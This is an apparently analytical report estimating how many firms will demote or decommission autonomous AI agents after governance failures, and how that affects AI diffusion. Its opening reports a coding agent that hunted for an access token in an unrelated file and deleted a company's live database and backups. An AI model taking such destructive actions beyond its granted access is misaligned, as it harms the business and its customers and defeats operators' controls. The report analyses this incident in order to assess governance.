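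Changing permissions works only if the firm knows what an agent can reach. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes how a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a car rental platform, in April 2026. The agent was working in a staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It decided to delete a storage volume, looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Tightening the permissions on the agent's own account would not have helped, because the token carried far more authority than the job needed.

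Many firms would also have trouble stopping an agent quickly. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* reports a survey by the security company Salt Security in which 17.5% of respondents could interrupt their agents automatically and 12.5% fully tracked what the agents did. Retiring an agent takes more work than demoting it, since someone has to find and cancel every credential it holds. The Cloud Security Alliance found that only 21% of organizations had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them.

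Firms can also withdraw autonomy one task at a time. In the alliance's survey, 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review the riskier ones. After a bad refund, such a firm can require approval for refunds above $100 and change nothing else. Denver did something similar when it kept automated baggage handling on one concourse, but the contractor first had to build a simplified system. Task-by-task control favors demotion over decommissioning. It also makes demotions harder to count, because a manager who moves one task to the approval list may not consider it a demotion.

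The owner of a faulty stock system could expect the same faults the following year. With an agent, a better model may arrive within months, so waiting has some value. Suppose human approval costs $20,000 a month, and there is a 50% chance that a model due in six months will be reliable enough to restore autonomy worth $2 million a year. Waiting costs $120,000 and has an expected gain of $1 million over the following year. This favors pauses and demotions over permanent shutdown, but it also gives managers an excuse to carry on in the hope that the next version fixes the problem. A better model cannot supply a missing control, and Aquino warns that agents fail harder as they improve. A more capable agent might have found the PocketOS token sooner.

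Many agents arrive inside software that a firm has bought. A late-2024 survey in S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) found that 26% of respondents used AI tools built into existing software, the same share as used stand-alone tools from their employer. More recently, firms bought 76% of their AI use cases rather than building them, up from 53% in 2024, according to a figure that a Brainpool AI list of statistics attributes to the investment firm Menlo Ventures. A customer can usually switch off a bundled agent and keep the rest of the software, but only the supplier can repair the agent, and there may be no setting that reduces its authority. Bundling therefore favors decommissioning when somebody notices a problem. But when nobody chose the agent, nobody may be responsible for it, and the firm accepts the risk out of habit.

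Demoting an agent also requires people to approve its actions, and the staff who could do so may have left. Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion that were piloting or had deployed agents or other autonomous technology. About 80% reported workforce reductions, and companies with high returns had made cuts about as often as those with low returns. The survey does not show that the departed staff used to do the agents' work. But if an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each needs two minutes of review, a firm that demotes it needs about nine full-time approvers. Without them, managers may leave the agent's authority unchanged, or officially demote it but let a few tired people approve everything. Klarna was able to recruit customer service staff again, but most specialist jobs are harder to fill.

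Birmingham's tool for matching bank statements was custom-built, so its faults harmed one council. The PocketOS agent came from Cursor, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and deleted data held by the infrastructure provider Railway, and all three suppliers have many other customers. If an update made a popular model less reliable, thousands of firms could have incidents in the same week. That could cause a wave of rollbacks, but the supplier might also fix the model for everyone before most managers had decided what to do. There is too little evidence on either outcome to judge which is more likely.

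Competition favors accepting the risk of autonomous agents, because a firm that demotes its agents while rivals extend theirs risks being slower or more expensive. In a January–April survey by Gartner (2026), 85% of functional leaders planned to spend more on AI this year, even though only 22% of organizations had scaled it across several business units. CIO Dive reports that more than half of chief executives said their companies automated only specific tasks, but only 13% expected that to be true at the end of 2028. More than a quarter planned to use AI mainly without human intervention. However, executives may not carry out these plans, and they may want more automation to save money, whatever competitors do.

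### Does the comparison hold at all?

A skeptic could say that enterprise systems are no guide to what will happen with agents, because a reference class is useful only if its members share whatever determines the outcome. Companies kept bad stock and payroll systems because removing one meant moving years of data, rebuilding links to other software and retraining staff. An agent holds few of the company's records and works in the company's systems much as an employee does, so those systems remain when it stops. By this reasoning, the better comparison is with an employee who loses signing authority after a costly mistake.

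The skeptic is right about demotion. No study of enterprise systems counted demotions, and none of those systems could lose authority as easily as an agent can. A forecaster should estimate demotions only from evidence about agents.

The argument is weaker for decommissioning, because how hard software is to remove also depends on the work it does. When courts halted the programs that assessed people for care benefits, officials had to rush to replace them. A firm would have a similar problem removing an agent that has paid its invoices for two years if its accountants have left. Firms likewise hesitate to dismiss the only employee who can do a job. Managers can also hide or ignore bad news about an agent, just as they did with baggage and settlement systems. The earlier starting range of 10% to 25% for full withdrawal of a damaged core system within two years is therefore still a reasonable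 guide for agents that do core work.

### The estimate as a chain

A firm counts toward Gartner's forecast if it runs an autonomous agent, has a serious incident by December 31, 2027, traces the incident to weak governance, and then demotes or decommissions at least one agent. Suppose 60% of firms run autonomous agents, 60% of those have an incident, 70% of those blame governance, and 80% of those roll back an agent. The share of all firms that meet the forecast is

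0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.20

or about 20%. Leaving out the first number gives the share among firms with autonomous agents, about 34%. These inputs only illustrate the method, but they show how demanding the forecast is. Even if every enterprise ran autonomous agents, the result would still be below 40%.

Each probability applies only to firms that have passed the earlier steps. It also covers the whole period, because a firm with several incidents has several chances to react. If one incident has a 56% chance (0.7 × 0.8) of leading to a rollback, three independent incidents have a 91% chance of causing at least one. The real increase would be smaller, since a firm that keeps its agents after one incident will probably keep them after the next.

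### Low, central and high cases

Surveys disagree widely about how many firms run autonomous agents. In one Gartner survey, only 17% of organizations had deployed any agent, and Gartner (2025) found that just 15% were considering fully autonomous ones. But the Cloud Security Alliance found that 53% had agents with autonomy for low-risk tasks and another 13% had fully autonomous agents, for a total of 66%. In *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. A central estimate that 50% of firms will run autonomous agents at the end of 2027 seems fair, with 25% if adoption is slow and 75% if it is fast.

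In the alliance's survey, 65% of respondents had had an agent-related incident in the past year. Of those, 43% had suffered operational disruption and 61% data exposure, or about 28% and 40% of all respondents. If *a* is the yearly rate and the risk stays constant, the chance of at least one incident in the forecast's 19 months is 1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>19/12</sup>. This gives 41% for disruption, 55% for data exposure and 81% for an incident of any kind. The low case rounds the disruption result to 40%, and the high case rounds the result for any incident to 80%. The central case is 60%, slightly above the result for data exposure, because firms are adding agents.

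Other surveys mostly support the lower half of this range. The News International gave a worldwide figure of 31% for agents breaking policy in ways that affected the business or its customers. According to Mills, the standards body BSI found that three in four businesses had an AI failure in the past year, but that figure covers AI of every kind. Mills counts the PocketOS deletion as one of only 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK's AI Security Institute logged this year, and that public record is far too small to represent what happens inside companies.

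How often firms blame their own controls is less certain. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a September survey of 3,221 executives at large organizations in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the previous year, and 40% of those organizations had changed their governance policy or framework in response. Some of the others may have blamed a missing control and fixed it without changing any policy, so 40% is a reasonable low value. The central value, 70%, comes from Sinch's results if made-up content does not count as a governance failure, although Sinch asked only about governance reasons. The high value, 85%, assumes that investigators can nearly always name a control that would have helped.

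The last input, the share of firms that roll back an agent after an incident they blame on a gap in their controls, has to be a judgment. Perhaps 15% to 30% of firms neither close the gap nor reduce the agent's authority, and the rest either repair the gap or roll back an agent. The 80% in the worked example is probably too high, because it would mean that almost no firms only repair the gap. A central value of 60% could include 45% that only demote agents and 15% that decommission at least one. That split fits both the range from enterprise systems and the estimate that a fifth to a third of rollbacks end in permanent shutdown. The low value of 30% applies if most firms repair the gap instead, and the high value of 85% applies if almost every firm that acts reduces some agent's authority.

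| Input | Low | Central | High | Sourced or judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms running autonomous agents by the end of 2027 | 25% | 50% | 75% | Judged, from surveys that disagree |
| Serious incident by then | 40% | 60% | 80% | Low and high sourced from the Cloud Security Alliance, with the period extended; central judged |
| Firm traces it to governance | 40% | 70% | 85% | Low sourced from Nordqvist, central from Sinch; high judged |
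| Firm demotes or decommissions at least one agent | 30% | 60% | 85% | Judged |
| **Result, all firms** | **1%** | **13%** | **43%** | |
| **Result, firms with autonomous agents** | **5%** | **25%** | **58%** | |

Only the high case exceeds 40% of all firms, and it requires all four inputs to be high at once. If half of firms run autonomous agents, 80% of those firms would have to roll one back to reach 40%, so the other three inputs would have to average about 93%.

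Sinch's results provide a separate check on the central estimate of 13%. CXM's *Most Enterprises Have Had to Pull a Live AI Agent Offline* reports that 88% of organizations expected to have a live customer-facing agent by the end of 2026, and that 74% of deployers had rolled one back. If 60% of the organizations reporting a rollback had demoted or decommissioned an agent, rather than pausing it or restoring an earlier version, and the agent could act alone in 40% of those cases, then about 16% of organizations would have demoted or decommissioned an autonomous agent (0.88 × 0.74 × 0.6 × 0.4). This is close to the central estimate, but the 60% and 40% are guesses, and the respondents all came from large organizations. If every agent counted as autonomous, the result would be 39%, almost exactly Gartner's number. The definition of "autonomous" could therefore determine whether the forecast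 seems to come true.

Firms' reliance on the same models makes the outcome less predictable than the central case suggests. If 1,000 firms with autonomous agents each have a 25% chance of a rollback and act independently, the share that roll back will almost certainly be between 22% and 28%. But the same average could come from a 75% chance that 15% of firms roll back and a 25% chance that a widespread model failure causes 55% to do so. In that case, there would be a one-in-four chance of the share exceeding 40%.

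Allowing for this, the forecast has perhaps a 5% chance of coming true if it means 40% of all enterprises, and about a 25% chance if it means 40% of those with autonomous agents. Both probabilities are judgments, and a reader who disagrees with an input can replace it and redo the multiplication.

### Counting agents and lasting abandonment instead

To turn a share of firms into a share of agents, a forecaster has to guess how many autonomous agents each firm runs. If *F* is the share of firms that demote at least one agent, each firm has *n* agents and demotions are independent, the share of agents demoted is 1 − (1 − *F*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>. With *F* at 25% and ten agents per firm, that is about 3%. The low case assumes 50 agents per firm and the high case three. Since demotions within a firm tend to cluster, the share of agents could be well above 3% even if the share of firms stays at 25%.

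The forecast for lasting abandonment also depends on the share of firms that, after a rollback, stop using agents for that work and plan no replacement. Sinch's spending figures suggest this share is below 10%. The three cases use 2%, 5% and 10%, all of which are estimates based on judgment.

| What the forecaster counts | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with autonomous agents that demote or decommission one | 5% | 25% | 58% |
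| All firms that do so | 1% | 13% | 43% |
| Autonomous agents demoted or decommissioned | 0.1% | 3% | 25% |
| All firms that abandon agents for some purpose | 0.02% | 0.6% | 4% |

In the central case, about 126 of every 1,000 firms roll back an agent after a governance failure, and six of those firms stop using agents for the work that agent did. Reporting all 126 as "abandonment" would exaggerate it about twentyfold. The last row leaves out firms that give up on agents because of cost or poor results, and there may be more than six of those.

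### How 100 firms might respond

In the central case, 60 of every 100 firms that run autonomous agents have a serious incident, and 42 of those 60 blame governance. About 25 of the 42 demote or decommission an agent. Roughly half of the other 17 only repair the gap, and the rest carry on as before.

The other two outcomes are much more common when responses are counted across all of a firm's agents. Based on the Economist Enterprise survey, perhaps 70 of the 100 firms knowingly accept some gap in their controls. The Cloud Security Alliance's finding that 82% of organizations had discovered unknown agents suggests that around 80 have some shadow use. The numbers add up to more than 100 because the groups overlap. If the three responses were independent, about 14 firms would show all of them.

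Most of that shadow use is unrelated to rollbacks, which probably push less than a tenth of the affected work into shadow use. Risk acceptance is likely to be the most important of the three responses for the forecast. A firm that restricts the agent that caused trouble but leaves five others with the same gap counts as only one rollback.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

On July 29, 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that by the end of 2025, organizations would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept, a small trial that tests whether an idea works. It cited poor data, inadequate risk controls, rising costs and unclear business value. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* put the actual share at 50% or more, so the prediction came true, though Gartner had underestimated the number.

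That success supports the May 2026 forecast less than it first appears to. A forecast of "at least 30%" is wrong only if the actual figure is lower, and this one may already have been true when Gartner made it. S&P Global surveyed 1,006 people in October and November 2024, three to four months after the forecast, and found that the average organization was scrapping 46% of its AI proofs of concept. The share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives before launch had risen from 17% to 42% in a year. These results are the best independent check on the forecast, but only a rough one, because S&P Global asked about AI projects in general.

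Gartner also assessed its own forecast six months before the deadline. In a June 2025 webinar, *The Top 10 Reasons Why GenAI Projects Fail*, it reported that more than half of generative AI projects were failing. Neither the webinar's description nor the later article explains how Gartner calculated that share.

Poor risk controls were one of several reasons the GenAI projects failed, whereas the May 2026 forecast depends on governance alone. In Computer Weekly's *Why 50% of GenAI projects fail*, the Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran called lack of business value the most fundamental reason. The abandoned projects had also never gone live, so they are a better guide to Gartner's June 2025 forecast of canceled projects than to the May 2026 one.

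Some projects continue without succeeding. In *Agentic AI Use Cases*, a podcast about a later S&P Global study, Hanselman and Johnston (2026) say that many initiatives remain stuck in limited deployment, though organizations think most projects deliver value. Agents could stall in the same way, and a firm that never gives an agent the authority it planned to has no need to demote it.

By its own count, Gartner's older forecasts were mostly accurate. Computerworld's *Then and now . . . do IT analysts ever get it right?* reports that in 1997 Gartner reviewed 400 planning assumptions from 1992 and judged 71% of them accurate. The rate was 73% for platforms and operating systems and 68% for enterprise applications and their development. Timing was a common problem. For example, Gartner had expected most leading software-design tools to support object-oriented methods by 1994, but most took until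 1998. Computerworld also found many analysts' forecasts so cautiously worded that it was hard to call them right or wrong.

Gartner's competitor Forrester reviews its own predictions, but its *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* covers only some of the hits and misses, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it.

A 71% success rate would be a poor starting point for the May 2026 forecast because Gartner did the scoring, the forecasts were about different things, and much more specific evidence now exists. The old review is more useful for predicting whether Gartner will declare success. Gartner's release describes Level 4 agents as acting autonomously, but doesn't specify whether the forecast covers only that level or what counts as a demotion. The company could therefore count any customer-service agent that lost some authority. By that loose count, the share among large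 firms may already exceed 40%.

### What to watch in 2027

The most useful evidence would be a survey of firms with autonomous agents, with separate questions about demotion, decommissioning, pauses and returns to an earlier version. Its results would replace the last three inputs with a single measured number. If rollbacks happen at a steady rate, in the central case about 18% of these firms would have demoted or decommissioned an agent by the end of June 2027. For the total to reach 40% by December, the June figure would have to be about 30%. A random sample of 200 firms would be large enough to distinguish 18% from 30%.

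Until someone runs that survey, readers can use changes in existing survey results to adjust individual inputs. The table shows how each change would affect the central estimate of 13% of all firms, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Observation in 2027 | Input it changes | New estimate for all firms |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of firms have agents acting alone in live systems | First, from 50% to 75% | 19% |
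| Adoption stalls at a quarter of firms | First, from 50% to 25% | 6% |
| Serious incidents become half as common | Second, from 60% to 30% | 6% |
| Executives still report governance changes after only 40% of incidents | Third, from 70% to 40% | 7% |
| Firms that already allowed unreviewed actions start requiring approval again | Fourth, from 60% to as much as 85% | Up to 18% |

The last observation needs careful interpretation because Plumb's headline figures also count firms that only plan to allow unreviewed software changes. The share that already allows them was 32% in August 2026. A fall in that share would be much better evidence, especially if the survey followed the same firms over time.

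A failure that affected many users of one model would call for a bigger revision than anything in the table. The first reports would probably give the number of firms that had switched their agents off, but the number of those agents that had their old authority back a month later would matter more for Gartner's forecast.

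## Working out the effect on the pace of AI diffusion

The central estimate is that about 13% of firms will have rolled back an autonomous agent by the end of 2027, and that fewer than 1% will have given up using agents for some purpose. Even so few withdrawals could slow the spread of agents if they deter firms that have never used one, but they could have almost no effect if new users arrive much faster than old ones leave. To tell which, a forecaster needs a way to measure diffusion and a model of how firms start and stop using agents.

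### How surveys count users

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains that each round goes to 200,000 of 1.2 million firms, so a given firm answers once every 12 weeks. The share of users rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% around the end of September 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that about 35% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in June 2026, up from 12% in the autumn of 2023. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on telephone interviews with 3,503 UK businesses. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham,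 2026) reports that 32% of businesses in that survey used AI, double the previous year's share.

Other surveys get higher figures because they count different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of US firms used AI last winter, but that those firms accounted for 32% of employment. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. That figure appears to come from Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers are not representative of American businesses.

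Many users also make little use of AI. In the Census paper, 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, and the executives Yotzov and colleagues spoke to averaged 1.5 hours of use a week. Hale (2026), in *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI*, reports that the average number of AI tools rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 in three years. That average probably understates growth, because recent adopters tend to start with one tool, which lowers the average.

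Changes in survey wording can look like changes in AI use. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo used Census data for a chart headed "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". Two months later the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI "in producing goods or services" to AI in any business function, so nobody can extend that chart with newer data. On the new question, use at firms with 250 or more employees rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October. The Bureau then replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" to comply with a presidential order. According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), 13.9% of businesses are now unsure whether they use it, more than before, though no one has shown that the new name caused the increase. A fall in reported use in 2027 could therefore reflect a change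 in the questionnaire rather than firms giving up on AI.

These surveys cover AI in general, but the consulting firm McKinsey has figures for agents specifically. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organizations with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%.

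### Why purchases run ahead of use

Firms often buy software long before they use it. *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (Kemerer, 1992) suggests that companies bought expensive tools for designing software and then left them unused partly because managers misjudged the learning curve. In 1999 Robert Fichman and Chris Kemerer named the general pattern the assimilation gap, which they defined as the "difference between the pattern of cumulative acquisitions and cumulative deployments" (quoted in Mithani and Ravichandran, 2010, *Population Firm Interaction and the Dynamics of Assimilation Gap*).

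The size of the gap depends on how fast firms buy and how long each takes to put its purchase to use. Suppose 20 firms buy an agent platform each year and each needs two years to get agents working. At any time, about 40 firms will have bought a platform but not yet deployed agents. If each needed only six months, the gap would shrink to 10 firms with the same sales.

Mithani and Ravichandran list causes of delay from earlier research, including a lack of know-how, uninterested senior managers, poor support services and perceived risk. Some firms also delayed because they had no clear use for the product to begin with. *Going Beyond the Dominant Paradigm for Information Technology Innovation Research* (Fichman, 2004) describes social contagion, in which the pressure to adopt grows with the number of firms that already have. Fichman also warns against assuming that every innovation deserves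 to spread, since technologies end up anywhere from universal use to total abandonment.

In Mithani and Ravichandran's computer simulation, the gap widens as firms imitate one another, then narrows as knowledge spreads and the imitators learn to use what they bought. This shows that a large gap can be temporary. Complexity delays the peak, while a large advantage over the old way of working brings it forward. Agents have both, so the simulation doesn't show when their gap would peak.

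Missing controls can hold up the deployment of agents. A company may have paid for an agent that could issue refunds but let it only draft them, because nobody has built the approval limits or the audit trail. Demoting an agent puts a firm back in this position, and the change does not appear in sales figures. Workers may also use AI before their firm buys it. In the Census paper, workers used AI for their tasks at 23% of firms, more than the 18% that reported using it in a business function, and some of that use occurred without formal adoption.

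### The productivity J-curve

Even firms that deploy a technology may see no gain for years. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) attributes part of this delay to measurement. A technology with many uses, such as the computer, needs new processes, skills and business models around it. Official statistics count the labor and money spent building these as inputs, but mostly fail to count the results as output. Measured productivity growth is therefore lower than actual growth at first, and higher later, when firms benefit from what they built.

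Suppose 100 employees produce $20 million of goods a year. The firm takes ten of them off their usual work for a year to redesign its processes for agents, set permissions, and build logs and tests. Output falls to $18 million with the same payroll, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even if the new processes and controls are worth more than the lost goods. The next year all 100 return to work and produce $23 million. The whole increase appears as a gain in measured productivity, although part of it is a return on the previous year's investment.

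The effect can be large. After adjusting for such investments around computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. In their 2018 working paper, they found that the effect for AI was small but growing.

Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. This fits the early part of a J-curve, but it also fits AI not being much use to them. A J-curve can explain any disappointing result unless someone says in advance when the gains should arrive. The executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, a forecast that readers can check.

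A firm may roll back an agent at the bottom of the curve, just before its spending on controls would have started to produce returns. A manager who has seen no benefit from that spending may blame the agent after its first serious incident.

### A model of starting and stopping

Let *U* be the share of firms that use agents, *a* the yearly rate at which non-users start, and *d* the yearly rate at which users stop. New users then arrive at the rate *a*(1 − *U*) and leave at the rate *dU*. The share stops changing when these are equal, which happens at

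*U* = *a* / (*a* + *d*)

If the starting rate *a* is 0.30 and the stopping rate *d* is 0.05, the long-run share is 86%. Doubling *d* to 0.10 lowers it to 75%. The gap between the current share and the long-run share shrinks by a factor of *e*<sup>−(*a* + *d*)</sup> each year, so the share approaches its long-run level faster when either rate is higher.

The calculation accounts for rollbacks by assuming that some users pause each year and return later. The central estimate that 25% of firms with autonomous agents roll one back within 19 months implies a rate of about 0.18 a year. The table starts with 25% of firms using agents, close to the latest Census figure for AI of any kind.

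| Case | *a* | *d* | Users after three years | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.30 | 0.05 | 64% | 86% |
| Users stop twice as often | 0.30 | 0.10 | 60% | 75% |
| Non-users start half as often | 0.15 | 0.05 | 48% | 75% |
| Non-users start twice as often | 0.60 | 0.05 | 83% | 92% |
| Base case, with pauses of one month on average | 0.30 | 0.05 | 64% | 85% |
| Base case, with pauses of one year on average | 0.30 | 0.05 | 56% | 74% |

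Month-long pauses barely affect diffusion, and the table overstates their effect by treating every rollback as a complete stop. Most rollbacks are probably demotions, and a firm that demotes an agent still uses it. Permanent abandonment also has little effect. If 5% of rollbacks end that way, they add about 0.009 to *d*, which lowers the long-run share from 86% to 84%.

Halving the rate at which firms start using agents leads to the same long-run share of users as doubling the rate at which they stop, but after three years it leaves that share 12 percentage points lower than doubling the stopping rate does. While most firms are still non-users, their decisions affect the pace of diffusion more than users' decisions do. A widely reported rollback could therefore slow diffusion more by discouraging firms that read about it from starting than by reducing use at the firm that carried it out.

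A shared failure is more serious. In the base case, 56% of firms use agents after two years. Suppose a fault in a popular model then makes 40% of them stop at once, which cuts the share to 33%. If those firms return at the same rate as other non-users start, the share takes about 19 months to get back to 56%, and every later milestone is delayed by the same amount. The long-run share is still 86%. If they return after three months on average, as a company might after a pause like Waymo's first one this year, the share is only about three percentage points below the base case six months after the failure. If no firms stop but the scare halves the rate at which new ones start for a year, the delay is nearly eight months.

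The model assumes that the rates stay constant and all firms are alike. If firms copy one another, as Fichman suggests, *a* would rise and fall with the number of users, and a wave of withdrawals would also discourage newcomers.

### What the surveys imply about the rates

The Census share rose by 7.3 points in 46 weeks. If 5% of users stop each year, *a* has to be about 0.12 to produce that growth, and the long-run share is 70%. If 20% stop, *a* has to be about 0.16, and the long-run share is 44%. We can't tell these cases apart from the published share, because it shows only the net effect of firms starting and stopping. Since firms answer repeatedly, the Bureau could in principle follow them and count the ones that stopped, which would help this forecast more than another survey of adoption.

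Large US firms are moving faster. With *d* at 0.05, the rise from about 30% to 41% implies that *a* is around 0.27, close to the base case. McKinsey's flat 22% for smaller organizations has the same ambiguity as the Census share. Perhaps hardly any of them are starting to scale agents, or perhaps many are starting while just as many stop.

Another way to look for obstacles is to compare what firms planned with what they did. TechInformed describes *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025, over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match for the first half of 2025. If weak governance were blocking planned adoption, actual use should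 have fallen short of expectations. But only the totals match, and firms that dropped their plans may have been offset by others that adopted AI without planning to. The totals are also weak evidence about autonomy, because they count a firm that switches on a chatbot the same as one that lets an agent pay suppliers.

### Slow organizations or fast models

The best-known case for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products, the decision to adopt them, and their diffusion through society. Advances in methods do not lead directly to diffusion, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that diffusion is especially slow where mistakes endanger people.

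In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories. Replacing steam engines with electric motors brought limited gains until owners rearranged their factories around the new power source. He expects AI's transformative effects to take decades, partly because systems don't reliably do everything they can do. Agents can't easily learn reliability from internet text, so developers have to improve it through actual use, as they did with self-driving cars. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that people can shape AI's effects when they deploy it, and that many limits on its power should be external to the system. On this view, rolling back an agent is an ordinary part of AI's diffusion.

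The argument depends on organizations continuing to control how fast AI spreads. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic's reply, summarizes the essay's expectation that controlling AI will make up a growing part of people's jobs. Human attention would then limit the pace of diffusion. If firms instead approve requests without reading them, or let agents supervise one another, they remove that limit and much of the safety.

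Others expect competition and better models to overcome such limits. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Competitors pressure a firm to let its agents work alone, and a more reliable model makes many approvals unnecessary. Agents can also do some of the reorganizing. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with agentic coding tools. If the same tools can connect an agent to old systems and write its tests, the factory comparison is weaker, because electric motors could not redesign a factory.

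This case holds only if autonomy remains profitable after the cost of incidents, and if customers and insurers tolerate those incidents. Competition could even slow diffusion if firms learned to attract customers by being cautious, though there is little sign of that yet.

The data so far support both sides. Large organizations are scaling agents quickly, and UK use has nearly tripled in under three years, which is fast for business software. But counts of firms show how many have adopted the technology, while most of the essay's argument is about how extensively they use it. Executives' 1.5 hours of use a week and lack of visible results suggest slow diffusion, though those answers, published in February 2026, predate much of this year's growth in agents. A better test would be the share of agents that keep high authority in areas such as payroll, where mistakes are costly. If that share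 rises quickly through 2027 without a matching rise in controls, competitive pressure is probably outweighing concerns about governance.

### When slower adoption is better

A delay does not necessarily do harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can switch to a more productive technology that may also do damage. Society learns about the danger over time. In their model, the best adoption path is convex, meaning that it starts slowly and speeds up, which makes sense if each year without disaster makes the technology look safer.

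Surprisingly, faster progress calls for slower adoption if the damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, because the possible harm grows along with the benefit. The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* adds that the damage must also be large. Unregulated firms make inefficient choices because they don't bear all the damage. Applying the same rule to every sector helps but generally does not fully correct this.

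Gans (2024) also asks how fast AI should spread while its harms are uncertain, and shows that the answer depends heavily on how society learns about them. If regulators discover harms mainly by watching AI in real use, they learn little by waiting, and faster adoption may be better, particularly if it is reversible.

An example shows why the two models can lead to different advice. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a new kind of agent is safe and brings society $2 million a year, and a 20% chance that it is harmful and costs society $10 million a year. Using it for a year before anyone knows whether it is safe has an expected loss of $400,000. Once people know, they can use it if it is safe and avoid it if it is harmful, which is worth $1.6 million a year on average. The table gives expected totals over two years if people find out after the first year.

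| What reveals the harm | Can firms withdraw the agent? | Adopt now | Wait a year, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, without any use | Yes | $1.2 million | $1.6 million |
| Research, without any use | No | −$0.8 million | $1.6 million |
| Only real use | Yes | $1.2 million | $0 |
| Only real use | No | −$0.8 million | $0 |

Immediate adoption is the better choice only when people must use the agent to learn about it and can still withdraw it, and even then a small trial is better. If 5% of firms try the agent for a year while the rest wait for the result, the expected loss in the first year is $20,000, but the expected net gain over two years is nearly $1.6 million.

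Agents seem closest to the third row, because internal tests miss many failures and firms can usually withdraw an agent quickly while they still have staff to do its work. But the lessons are lost if firms hide incidents or never detect them. Easy rollback therefore favors trying agents early, provided firms begin with a few and keep the means to stop them.

### Do good controls speed adoption?

Many people who sell or recommend governance argue that controls speed up adoption, because a manager who can limit an agent and undo its mistakes will delegate more to it. Some indirect evidence supports this. Most CIOs in Dataiku's survey said that gaps in traceability or explainability had delayed or stopped AI projects, and Sinch found that financial firms with more mature guardrails were further along in deployment. But firms with many agents have more reason to build guardrails, so adoption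 may lead to guardrails rather than the other way around.

Other evidence suggests the opposite, at least in the short run. In a US survey by the consulting firm EY (2026), senior leaders were willing to accept slower rollouts and higher overhead to govern autonomous systems, protect their data and depend less on a single vendor. In the University of Melbourne study, employees at organizations with stronger AI governance used AI slightly less often.

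Both findings can be true if controls slow initial adoption but prevent later withdrawals. Suppose that *a* is 0.30 and *d* is 0.10 without good controls, and that requiring controls lowers both by 0.05. If 25% of firms use agents at the start, adoption with controls falls behind by about one point in the first year and catches up after a little more than three years. In the long run, 83% of firms use agents with controls and 75% without them. If controls lowered *d* only to 0.09, the long-run share would be about 74%, and adoption would stay lower permanently. The claim therefore depends on how many withdrawals the controls prevent, which nobody has measured.

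The effect on pace also depends on the kind of control. An approval step takes staff time for every action, so the total grows with use, while a tested way to undo actions takes the most work at the beginning and then lets the agent work alone. Uncertainty about future rules may discourage firms more than the rules themselves do. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. That study concerned inventors rather than users, but a firm unsure who will pay for an agent's mistakes has a similar reason to wait.

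A company with many departments could test whether controls speed adoption by giving a tested undo tool to a random half of them and to the rest a year later. If controls do speed adoption, the departments that got the tool first should hand more work to agents during that year and withdraw less of it after incidents.

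## Working out the effect on safety norms

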